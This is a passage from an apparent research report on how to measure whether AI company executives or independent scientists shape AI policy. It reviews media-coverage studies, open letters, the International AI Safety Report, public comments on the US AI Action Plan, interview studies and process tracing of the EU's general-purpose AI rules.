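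A comparable count would mean little for the EU's rules. The footnotes in the AI Act refer almost entirely to other EU laws and official documents, because they are there to connect the Act to existing law, not to justify it with research. The most prominent expert source in its introductory text is a set of ethics guidelines from 2019. The European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to write them, so they can't be credited to company executives or independent scientists alone. For the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a citation count could miss the influence of the independent experts who led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, because they could shape the text without being cited in it.

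Two plans are too few to rank anyone, and both are about economic growth. Scientists might do better in a document about risk. Still, the counts do not suggest that official footnotes would reveal a clear winner.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is the obvious place to look for outside scientists' influence. Governments commissioned the review at the Bletchley Park summit, and Bengio leads it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, and about 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel.

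Officials asked for the review in advance and their nominees comment on drafts, so at least some people in each government have to read it, unlike a submission to a public docket. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who rarely appear in records of meetings with heads of government, were senior advisers to the 2025 edition. Bengio and the other writers had the final say over the content.

AI companies also reviewed drafts, so the review is not purely the work of outsiders. Casper and colleagues identified five people with undisclosed company ties, including two of the review's senior advisers, Percy Liang and Gaël Varoquaux. Under the rule for joint work, the review would fall into the mixed group even if Bengio counted as independent.

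The review would appear in neither group. Tran and colleagues list its 2025 edition as a technical report of the British science department, which published it. If a minister cited it, a coder following the rule for government publications would record one British official document citing another. The most important channel for outside scientists would then add nothing to the scientists' total, so a larger study should count citations to the review separately.

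Neither plan cites the review. None of the 30 footnotes in the American plan refers to it, although the first full edition had come out six months earlier. The British plan appeared about two weeks before that edition, and its first 20 footnotes don't mention the interim version either. The British omission is surprising because the government had paid for the review's secretariat. The most likely explanation is that Clifford was asked how Britain could gain from AI, while the review is about what could go wrong.

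A clearer example of uptake comes from California. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned and a group of academics published in June 2025, cites the review and repeats its division of AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. But the review reached California's politicians indirectly, through a report by other scholars. One of that report's three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, also heads an AI company.

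The review deliberately makes no policy recommendations, which probably helped governments with very different policies to support it. Researchers therefore have no recommendations to compare with later decisions, and even with many more citations it would be difficult to trace a particular decision to the review. A minister who reads that AI could help people make biological weapons might respond with a law, a testing programme or more research funding, and all three would be consistent with the text.

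Rishi Sunak's government decided to hold a summit on AI safety before it asked Bengio to lead the review, so the review cannot have caused the government's initial interest in the subject. It could still have influenced what officials did next, especially in countries that had paid less attention to these risks. To find out, a researcher would need policy drafts from before and after each edition, which are rarely public.

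## Shares of media coverage

News coverage lets executives and scientists reach ministers and voters without being invited to a meeting or responding to a consultation. In most counts, company representatives appear in AI news more often than academics. The size of the gap depends on what researchers count, and hardly any studies separate the companies that build advanced models from the rest of the technology industry.

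### Two early studies from Oxford

The most quoted figures come from the Reuters Institute, a centre for journalism research at Oxford University. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the unique sources and academia about 17%.

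The 60% figure describes what prompted an article, not whom it quoted. For example, a story about a product launch may quote a professor who thinks the product is dangerous. The source figures don't count repeat appearances, so they understate the presence of a chief executive whom newspapers quote every week.

A 2019 follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, covered only academics. The researchers counted mentions since 1980 in 114 news outlets of the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States, all with university email addresses. The 16% of scholars with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions. On average, they had about nine times as many mentions as scholars without such ties. In a statistical model that also adjusted for factors such as citations and career length, the ratio was about 35 in Britain and 21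 in the United States, but these estimates were very uncertain.

Only about 57 of the British scholars had appeared in the news, and at most 20 of those had industry ties. Most of the academics in the news were therefore independent, but those with industry ties made most of the appearances.

The study doesn't show that a company post makes a scholar famous, since companies were hiring prominent researchers and fame may have led to the post. Journalists also told the study's researchers that they go back to people who give quick, usable quotes, and some admitted reusing quotes from other outlets, which would turn a small early lead in coverage into a large one. The coding rule used here puts scholars with industry ties in the mixed group, so a newspaper that often quotes university professors on AI may still rarely quote independent scientists.

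### Why later counts disagree

The most cited recent figure comes from Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which analysed a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024. People who worked in commercial technology made up 67% of those quoted and 61% of those mentioned. Civil society groups supplied 6% of the people quoted and 3.5% of those mentioned, according to Barakat's summary of the full study, *Selective Perspectives*.

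These summaries give no separate figure for academics and omit the number of articles in the sample. Academics made up at most 27% of the people quoted, because that is the share left after the technology industry and civil society, and it also includes government. The technology industry's 67% includes anyone at a commercial technology firm, so the share for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must be smaller.

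Quotations are better evidence than mentions that a person's views reach readers, because a quotation includes at least a sentence of the person's own argument. An article about a court dismissing a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company X, one of Barakat's examples, has to mention Musk whether or not he has said anything.

Barakat also looked at whom the newspaper called an expert. People from companies appeared simply as "AI experts", while one article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". Barakat reads this as a sign that journalists assume expertise belongs mainly to the industry. That may be right, but the evidence consists of examples, and "outside" can also mean that a source has no commercial interest in the subject.

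The companies' lead is smaller when studies count the articles that cite each kind of source. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles about AI in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company, 134 cited a researcher or other expert who did not work for one, and at least 81 cited both. Only eight cited an activist. An article that quotes four executives and one professor counts once for each group, so this method does not capture the executives' larger share of the words. It does show that American reporters usually looked for somebody outside the companies.

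The same study suggests that a source's stake in a product affects coverage more than the source's employer does. Of the articles citing company people, 51% stressed AI's benefits over its costs, compared with 43% of those citing outside experts. But the figure was 71% when every source had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and 12% when none did. Some sources with a stake were university researchers describing systems they were building, and a count by affiliation would classify them as independent checks on the industry.

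The largest recent count is *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for corporate clients. It analysed 6,006 articles published by 500 news outlets worldwide between January and June 2026. Among the main groups of commentators, chief executives accounted for 30%, other senior executives 25%, regulators 22% and academics 14%. These executives come from every industry, including banks that were cutting jobs, and 11% of the chief executives' AI coverage concerned layoffs.

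Marketing-Interactive reports CARMA's 2025 figures as 43% for chief executives, 26% for academics and 20% for regulators. Those three groups left only 11% for everyone else, so CARMA can't have had a separate group of other executives as large as the one in 2026. Academics' share fell from 26% to 14% in 2026, but it is 19% if that group is removed from the 2026 figures. Some of the decline may therefore be real, and some probably comes from the new category.

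Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports that chief executives featured in "more than one in ten" of the 2025 articles. In the same data set, they made up 43% of commentators. Both figures can be correct, because most articles may have had no commentator from any of the groups, but the share of articles makes chief executives seem far less dominant.

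Academics wrote more opinion articles about AI than company representatives did in a study of Swedish newspapers. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched leading papers from January 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, company representatives 15, politicians 14, and campaigning or other non-commercial organisations ten. Another four had authors from both companies and universities. A professor can publish an opinion piece with only an argument and a willing editor, whereas news reporters mostly write about events, and companies create more of those.

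| Study | Coverage | Unit | Companies | Academics or outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six UK outlets, 2018 study | Unique sources | 33% | 17% |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, 2021–22 | Articles citing at least one | 75% | 64% |
| Barakat | New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | At most 27% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, early 2026 | Commentators in the main groups | 55% | 14% |
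| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish newspapers, 2000–2023 | Opinion pieces by author | 20% | 42% |

In these figures, companies led in news reporting by every unit, and the Swedish academics led where writers could argue their own case. The figures do not form a trend, because the countries, newspapers and units all change from row to row.

Birhane and colleagues, who catalogue the ways companies capture AI regulation, cite an analysis of 1,000 articles that found journalists quoted corporate actors far more than anyone else. The analysis comes from a 2023 study by Jonathan Tanner and John Bryden for the research group Rootcause. This finding is widely repeated but harder to place in the table. The Maybe's *Reframing AI in Civil Society*, an invitation to a talk by Tanner, describes a larger body of material, with 30,000 YouTube videos and thousands of print articles, so the 1,000 articles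 may be a subset.

Tanner and Bryden found no civil society voices among the 25 people and organisations that journalists quoted most. A top-25 list favours groups with a few famous representatives, and campaigners could have been quoted often through hundreds of little-known people without any of them making the list. The finding, as Birhane and colleagues quote it, also gives no information about scientists. The European AI & Society Fund's *Shaping the AI debate* goes further, saying that industry representatives "monopolise" coverage. The fund supported the research and pays for campaigns to change how people talk about AI, so it has a reason to put the result strongly.

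### Executives and scientists by name

Ideally, a comparison of AI company executives with independent scientists would count mentions of named people from both groups, such as Sam Altman and Stuart Russell, in the same set of articles. The published counts each cover only one of the groups.

CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives Altman 33% of the coverage of AI leaders in 2025, Musk 27%, Jensen Huang of Nvidia 13% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic 4%. In the first half of 2026, according to Sanchis, Musk had 30%, Altman 28% and Amodei 17%. All ten people on the 2026 list run companies, and their shares add up to 100%, so the percentages are shares of the coverage of those ten people, not of everyone who speaks about AI. The list would not show whether Yoshua Bengio, for example, appeared more often than Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who had 1%.

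The Reuters Institute's 2019 study is the nearest equivalent for scientists, but it counted mentions over four decades and ended three years before ChatGPT's release, so its figures cannot be combined with CARMA's. A researcher with access to a newspaper archive could quickly fill the gap by searching for a fixed list of executives and scientists over the same months, then coding a sample by hand to separate quotations from passing mentions and identify which concerned regulation.

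An executive's media coverage often has nothing to do with AI policy. Musk's 2026 total includes stories about the merger of his companies xAI and SpaceX, and Altman's includes stories about OpenAI's fundraising. Readers also may not believe the people they read about. CARMA surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries and found that they trusted academics' views on AI most, ahead of those of chief executives. A scientist with a tenth of Altman's coverage might still persuade more people per article, though the survey did not test persuasion.

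### The open letters of 2023

The open letter is scientists' best-known way of making news, and it turns an opinion into an event that reporters can cover. Two such letters appeared within ten weeks in 2023, and executives signed both.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, initiated the Future of Life Institute's March call for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Under the proposal, governments would impose a moratorium if laboratories refused. Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, then the head of the AI developer Stability AI. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did not sign. Musk had incorporated xAI that same month and was preparing to compete with the companies he was asking to stop.

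On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. Like the International AI Safety Report, the statement recommended no policy. This made it easier to support, but it also means there is no request to compare with what governments did.

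No government imposed the moratorium that the pause letter called for. The clearest official response came on 17 April 2023, when members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act published their own letter. They rejected some of the pause letter's more alarmist claims but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention, and they called for an international summit. Their response is good evidence that the pause letter reached lawmakers, but they were already working on rules for general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence that the letter changed the Act.

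In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the one-sentence extinction statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed a global panel of experts on AI. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years earlier, so the statement cannot explain why Europe decided to regulate AI. It may have helped bring extinction into a speech that would otherwise have focused on more familiar risks.

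The timing of events in Britain suggests that the statement may have influenced the government, but doesn't establish that it did. The government announced its AI safety summit eight days after the statement. But Rishi Sunak had met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis six days before the statement, and the official account of that meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. Officials had therefore already heard the warning from three of the people who would sign the statement. Even if the statement did influence Sunak, scientists would share the credit with the company executives who signed it.

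A policy action can also follow media coverage by coincidence. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, days after the pause letter made headlines. Its order concerned a data leak, the legal basis for using personal data and the lack of age checks, none of which related to a pause.

Some critics of the industry did not want the attention that the pause letter brought. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had led work on AI ethics at Google, and her co-authors replied that the letter distracted from present harms such as unfair treatment and disinformation. In the Swedish opinion pieces, Bruinsma and colleagues found growing emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Their sample was only 74 articles, but the result does not suggest that the two appeals made extinction the main subject of debate in Sweden.

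### Does coverage lead policy or follow it?

There are two main accounts of how news coverage and government policy are related. In the agenda-setting account, which dates to a 1972 study by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, the media influence which issues people think about much more than what they think about them. Heavy coverage of AI risk would then lead voters to care about it, and politicians would respond. In the rival account, reporters cover what governments and large companies are already doing, and quote the people who will be involved in the decision.

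Bruinsma and colleagues support agenda-setting by citing Swedish research by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck, which found that the public came to see issues as more important when they received more news coverage, except for issues low on the media's agenda. This links coverage to voters but doesn't show that voters influence laws. Other Swedish research, on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s, found that voters took their opinions from party representatives more than the parties took theirs from voters. While Swedish academics were writing more opinion pieces about AI than anyone else, the Swedish parliament said fairly little about it.

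Amodei's rise in CARMA's figures fits the rival account. His share of leaders' coverage went from 4% to 17%, which Sanchis attributes to Anthropic's public disputes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. Anthropic had been talking about safety for years but had received much less attention. In this case a conflict with people in power produced the coverage, though the coverage may then have affected the conflict.

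Vicsek and colleagues think that media coverage and political attention influence each other, which is probably right in general. That doesn't establish what happened in any particular case, though, and some cases may have a shared cause. For example, newspapers began covering ChatGPT and politicians began worrying about it at the same time, when it was released in November 2022. Coverage and political attention would have risen together even if neither had affected the other.

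To separate these explanations, a researcher would first count articles and parliamentary mentions of AI for each week, then test whether adding the previous week's articles improves a forecast of speeches based on earlier speeches alone. The reverse test would show whether speeches help to predict articles. Much of the parliamentary data already exists. Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled speeches about AI from the US Congress, the European Parliament and the legislatures of Singapore and Switzerland for 2014 to 2024. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers 33 parliaments and finds that AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026. Yearly totals cannot show whether a letter in March led to a debate in April, so the researcher would need the dated speeches.

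Comparing topics would help to rule out ChatGPT as the shared cause, because it raised interest in every aspect of AI, while the May statement was only about extinction. If the statement influenced politicians, mentions of extinction should have jumped in June 2023 while mentions of bias or copyright carried on as before. If all three rose together, the statement probably added little.

Government announcements are harder to use than speeches, because officials prepare them for weeks or months and often brief reporters beforehand. An article that appears before an announcement may still come after the decision. The most useful date is when officials first wrote the idea down, which is usually unknown until internal emails or early drafts become public. Officials may give their own accounts sooner, but a minister has good reason to say that a warning from famous scientists prompted a policy,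 and much less reason to credit a private conversation with a chief executive.

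## Comparing requests with outcomes, and asking insiders

Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what a government decided, while attributed influence relies on insiders' accounts of who was influential. Both come closer to measuring influence than counts of meetings or headlines do. Studies of AI policy have used both methods, and most of the results point to influence by industry. But a group can get what it wanted without having done anything, and insiders may name the people they already think of as powerful.

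### How preference attainment works

A researcher places three things on one scale: the earlier policy, each group's request, and the policy the government adopted. The distance between a group's request and the adopted policy shows how well the group did. Comparing that distance with the one between the request and the earlier policy shows whether the government moved toward the group or away from it.

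Suppose a country gives AI developers 30 days to report a serious safety incident, and its government cuts the limit to ten. An association of scientists had lobbied for five days. An association of insurers also wanted five days, but said so only in its members' newsletter and never contacted the government. The developers lobbied to keep the 30 days. The requests span 25 days, so each group's score is 1 − d/25, where d is the number of days between the limit it wanted and the new limit.

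| Group | Request | Distance from old limit (30 days) | Distance from new limit (10 days) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, who lobbied | 5 days | 25 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Insurers, who did not | 5 days | 25 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Developers, who lobbied | 30 days | 0 | 20 | 0.2 |

The insurers did nothing, yet they score as well as the scientists because both groups got a limit close to the one they wanted. The score is a correct measure of success, but it doesn't measure influence because the calculation leaves out what the government would have done if a group had stayed silent.

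The score can rank the groups in the wrong order. Suppose officials had privately drafted a five-day limit before anyone contacted them, and the developers persuaded them to raise it to ten. The developers would then be the only group that changed the rule, yet they have the lowest score. Researchers who haven't seen the draft can only measure from the old policy of 30 days. If they could measure from five days instead, they would find that the limit moved toward what the developers wanted.

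Groups also ask for more than they expect to get. If the developers asked for 30 days as a bargaining position but would have been content with ten, they got what they wanted and still score 0.2.

Few AI policies can be measured in a natural unit such as days, so coders usually have to judge whether the government adopted a request, partly adopted it or left it out. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns aimed at US agencies, made a similar judgement for a random sample of rules, coding by hand whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it sought.

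### The responses to the US AI Action Plan

America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 suits the method because the requests and the outcome are both public. The White House science office invited suggestions from 6 February to 15 March 2025. The official consultation page, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, holds 10,068 responses.

*What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), by the think tank IFP, found that about 93% of the comments came from individuals. Over 90% of the individuals' responses were very short and hostile to AI, and about 95% concerned copyright. IFP found 721 responses from organisations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that separately compared the comments with the plan, counted 755 responses from organisations.

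In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) compared the responses with the finished plan using topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They conclude that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and the development of AI. Individuals wrote more about AI's effects on their lives, and those concerns are less prominent in the plan.

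This is the most direct evidence that the plan resembles what companies wrote, but the plan can address a topic a company raised without taking that company's position. Meta and Anthropic both wrote about export controls, for example. Meta opposed controls on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while Anthropic wanted strict controls and formal restrictions on powerful models outside allied countries. Comparing only topics could credit both companies with influence, whichever way the government decided.

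The White House had also chosen the subject before anyone replied. President Trump's order of 23 January 2025 set the goal of American dominance in AI, and the invitation asked for actions that would sustain it and spare companies unnecessary burdens. Companies proposed such actions, while most individuals wrote about something else. The plan would therefore have resembled the companies' responses even if officials had read none of them.

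### A divided private sector

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied the same responses in *The People Have Spoken*, a month before the plan came out. They read 45 closely and used a language model to sort all 10,068 by type of organisation and by six outlooks on AI, such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate".

They found that companies broadly wanted American leadership and light regulation but disagreed about much else. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon prioritized speed. Microsoft and IBM emphasized trust and documentation, mostly through voluntary measures. Anthropic was almost alone in asking for mandatory safety tests. The venture capital firm True Ventures called assessments of algorithms' effects a "gut punch to startups".

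The close reading is more convincing than the automated labels. In a trial, two language models agreed on about 85% of the outlooks, which shows consistency but not accuracy. The model was also instructed to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance, so respondents who merely echoed its language could have received that label.

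Scientists are hard to identify in the totals. Carvão and colleagues put 9,318 of the 9,583 responses they kept under "civil society", which covers universities and private individuals but also JPMorgan Chase, PepsiCo and the US Chamber of Commerce. Their work is good evidence that industry had no single position, but weak evidence about what independent scientists wanted.

### Five requests and what became of them

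The table lists three requests from AI developers and two from academics and computing specialists, with the outcome of each. The sources for the requests are Carvão and colleagues and IFP, and the outcomes come mainly from IAPP's account of the plan.

| Request | Who asked | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal law that overrides state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Agencies may limit some funding to states with restrictive AI rules | Partly adopted |
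| Required tests of models for critical national security risks | Anthropic | Support for evaluating AI, but no required tests | Absent |
| Government support for open models | Meta | Support for open-source and open-weight AI | Adopted |
| Public funding for a shared computing resource for researchers | Academic institutions, the US Chamber of Commerce | A commitment to connect researchers to resources, in a plan with no force of law | Partly adopted |
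| Documentation that lets users and overseers trace how an AI system reached a result | The US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery | No such duty | Absent |

If an adopted request scores 1, a partly adopted one 0.5 and an absent one 0, the developers average 0.5 and the other group 0.25. Small changes in the coding would alter both averages. Anthropic also asked the government to strengthen its own ability to test models, and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists an "AI evaluations ecosystem" among the plan's headings. A coder who treated both kinds of testing as one request would mark it partly adopted, raising the developers' average to 0.67. A coder who thought a commitment to connect researchers to computing was enough would raise the other group's average to 0.5.

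The developers' average also obscures a conflict among them. Carvão and colleagues report that Anthropic and Amazon saw openness as a national security risk, so Meta's success was partly a loss for Anthropic.

The last two rows only roughly represent independent scientists. Universities have their own financial interest in public computing, and the Association for Computing Machinery has members in companies as well as universities. Neither row shows how the government treated warnings from scientists such as Stuart Russell.

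A request's full or partial adoption does not show who caused it either. The White House had already supported an unsuccessful attempt in Congress to stop states regulating AI, so by July it wanted the same thing as OpenAI and Google. The companies may have helped form that position, but comparing their letters with the plan cannot show whether they did. Universities and business both supported the computing request, so this comparison would credit them equally.

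### Silence, and policies that few people requested

IAPP found that the plan doesn't mention copyright, although many organisations and nearly all the individuals had raised it. The omission leaves existing law in place, but people disagreed about what that law allowed, so a coder can't easily say whether it helped the artists or the AI companies. In his speech announcing the plan, President Trump said that enforcing copyright should not hold back innovation. A study that scored only the document would miss this clearer signal, which the government gave the same day.

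Two other common requests, a national privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, are also missing. Even some organisations that shared the administration's enthusiasm for innovation wanted some safeguards. The government therefore did less to regulate AI than part of industry was willing to accept, which is hard to explain if it was simply doing what companies asked.

The White House also included things that few organisations had asked for. It made opposition to "woke AI" a top priority, which IAPP found only a few organisations had done. It also went further than the comments on export controls, chip manufacturing and the military's role in AI. These additions are some of the best evidence that the administration followed its own aims. A study that starts from a list of requests would miss them because it only looks for what was requested.

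### Do public comments change government rules?

In ordinary US rulemaking, agencies publish a proposed rule, collect comments, and then publish a final rule, so researchers can check whether the text changed after the comments arrived.

The best-known finding is from *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. Business's influence grew as its share of the comments rose. Earlier studies had found little sign of an advantage for business.

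Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, found a similar pattern at a later stage, when the White House budget office reviews agencies' rules. Among more than 1,500 regulations, rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public interest groups had. This is a correlation, and companies may lobby mostly on rules that officials are already inclined to change.

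Both results can be consistent with Love's finding that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Businesses make so many requests that they could win most of the changes agencies make and still lose most of their requests.

Success rates also vary with the type of request. *When Will They Listen?*, a study from the Mercatus Center, looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. A simple count of a company's successful requests would give a clarified definition the same weight as a policy change.

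Tran and colleagues cite research which found that mass comment campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules. They also cite studies that used computers to compare requests with final rules and found at best weak links between them.

These findings apply only loosely to the AI Action Plan. The White House was gathering ideas, not proposing a rule, and it published no draft to compare with the final version. The evidence of a business advantage concerns business in general and comes mostly from well before ChatGPT, so it does not establish that OpenAI has the same advantage over a computer science department.

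An agency can also give commenters what they want without any sign that it listened. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examined AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia and concluded that officials were unresponsive to the public. The American consultation, in 2024, was about open models and drew 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and that July the Commerce Department agency in charge recommended against restricting the models for now. Those commenters would score well on preference attainment, though Aaronson and Moreno found no real dialogue between them and the officials.

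### What groups wanted from the EU

The European Commission's consultations on AI allow a similar comparison. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) used them to study what companies and other groups outside government wanted. All types of group expressed concern about AI and supported some form of regulation. Businesses were less worried than the others and preferred looser rules, and the difference was larger in countries with strong AI industries.

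When every group wants some regulation, almost any law gives each group part of what it wanted, so it is more useful to compare requests with particular clauses, such as those on who must test a model and when. The consultations took place before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what groups wanted from the later rules on general-purpose models. Tallberg and colleagues measured only preferences. A preference attainment study could use their data on groups' positions, but it would still have to score the final Act against them.

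### Asking insiders who mattered

People who took part in a decision may know about phone calls, rejected drafts and threats that left no public record. But they also have reasons to describe events in a particular way. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. They may well value such comments, but few officials would tell a researcher that they gave in to pressure.

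Attributed influence can also favour different groups from other methods. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reports on the interest groups that policy historians credited with significant changes in US policy. The historians often named advocacy groups that claim to represent the public, although businesses and trade associations are far more numerous. Advocacy groups may have been responsible for many of these changes. But historians write about changes that happened, so a company that quietly prevents a law is unlikely to get credit.

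In the main interview study on AI, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked how AI companies influence policy, mostly in the United States. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The table gives the most common answers.

| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
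| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information about AI systems | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social prestige | 7 |
| Media capture | Shaping news coverage, which then affects policy | 7 |

A count of meetings would miss several examples of agenda-setting. Interviewees described companies arguing that regulation would cause the United States to lose a race with China, and promoting their own voluntary safety policies as the starting point for law. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage.

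The numbers show in how many interviews people treated a channel as important, not how often it worked. Wei and colleagues also showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most. This made the answers easier to compare, but it probably prompted people to name channels they would not have thought of themselves. The 15 mentions of agenda-setting would be stronger evidence if interviewees had raised it before seeing the table.

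Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and people who cite the study as evidence of capture should mention this. They mainly feared that companies would bring about weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although public debate about capture often focuses on large firms seeking strict rules that keep rivals out.

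### Who answered, and the pull of reputation

Only two of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews were with people listed as working in government, a current and a former congressional staffer. Five were with academics and researchers, and ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. Wei and colleagues did not contact anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. They tried to include a range of political views, but most interviewees observed government decisions or competed for officials' attention. Advocates who lost an argument have a motive to blame lobbying, while executives who won have a motive to credit the strength of their case.

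Reputation can also distort the answers of honest people. Someone who has heard for years that technology companies run Washington will find it natural to credit lobbying for a decision that favors those companies. People also recall a famous name more easily than the name of a committee lawyer who rewrote a clause.

For example, one interviewee recalled that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had moved to Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. The aide's move and the two seats are on record, but it is a guess that one led to the other. The representatives were presumably Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder. Schumer might have invited both without a former aide's help if he wanted the best-known names in technology.

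Interviews can also repeat evidence from elsewhere. One interviewee said that industry had 77% of high-level European Commission meetings on AI in 2023. Wei and colleagues trace this number to Corporate Europe Observatory, which also published the 86% figure. Treating the interview and the meeting count as separate confirmation would count one source twice.

The study's largest gap for comparing executives with independent scientists is that its questions covered only industry. Participants weren't asked whether Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell had changed an official's mind, so the results can't show that executives had more influence than scientists.

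In a fairer study, researchers would pick one decision and interview officials, company staff and scientists about it separately. They would first ask an open question about who influenced the decision, and only then show a list of names. The list could include a well-known person who had no part in the decision. The share of respondents who credited that person would be a rough measure of how much reputation affected the answers.

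### A catalogue of industry tactics

Birhane and colleagues looked for their 27 mechanisms of capture in news articles instead of interviewing insiders. They found 249 instances, but they say that this total does not measure the companies' power and that their results do not address whether the mechanisms affected regulation.

The total cannot serve that purpose because how common a tactic looks depends heavily on which articles a researcher collects. They drew 25 articles at random from a set that researchers had collected on capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits, which the team selected from more than 24,000 search results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and people moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%.

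Coding the articles also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped the labels they couldn't agree on. That procedure is reasonable, but another team coding the same articles might well arrive at a total far from 249.

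Some of the mechanisms aren't attempts to influence policy. Disregarding existing laws, including alleged breaches of copyright and privacy law, was among the most common. A company that breaks a privacy law and goes unpunished may weaken enforcement, but it has not necessarily changed any official's decision.

No matching catalogue exists for independent scientists, although many of the 27 mechanisms have counterparts among them. Scientists hold private meetings with officials, take government posts and run public campaigns, such as the letter calling for a pause in AI training. Researchers could search the same 100 articles for these activities under neutral names, but those articles were selected to find corporate influence, so they are a poor source on scientists. Researchers would need to choose a new sample by policy decision and apply the same codes to everyone who tried to affect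 each decision.

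## Tracing the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models suit process tracing, which checks the dated steps between a request and a decision. Leaks and freedom of information requests have exposed several drafts of the rules and many of the papers that companies sent to governments.

### Two tests for a claim of influence

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens a claim and how much failing weakens it. Two are especially useful for studying lobbying.

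In a hoop test, researchers look for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. For example, if a company caused a change in a draft, it must have made its request before the draft changed. Failing the test rules out the claim, but passing doesn't prove it, since several other groups may have asked for the same thing before the change.

In a smoking-gun test, researchers look for evidence that would be hard to explain if the claim were false. If an unusual phrase from a company's paper appears in the next draft of the law, that nearly confirms the claim. Finding no such match weakens the claim only slightly, because officials can adopt an idea in their own words.

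Both tests require judgment. The company and the officials may both have copied the phrase from a third document, and a company that made its first request by phone will seem to have asked too late. Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly. A 2019 addendum to the article notes that rival explanations need not exclude each other.

### From the 2021 proposal to the Parliament's text

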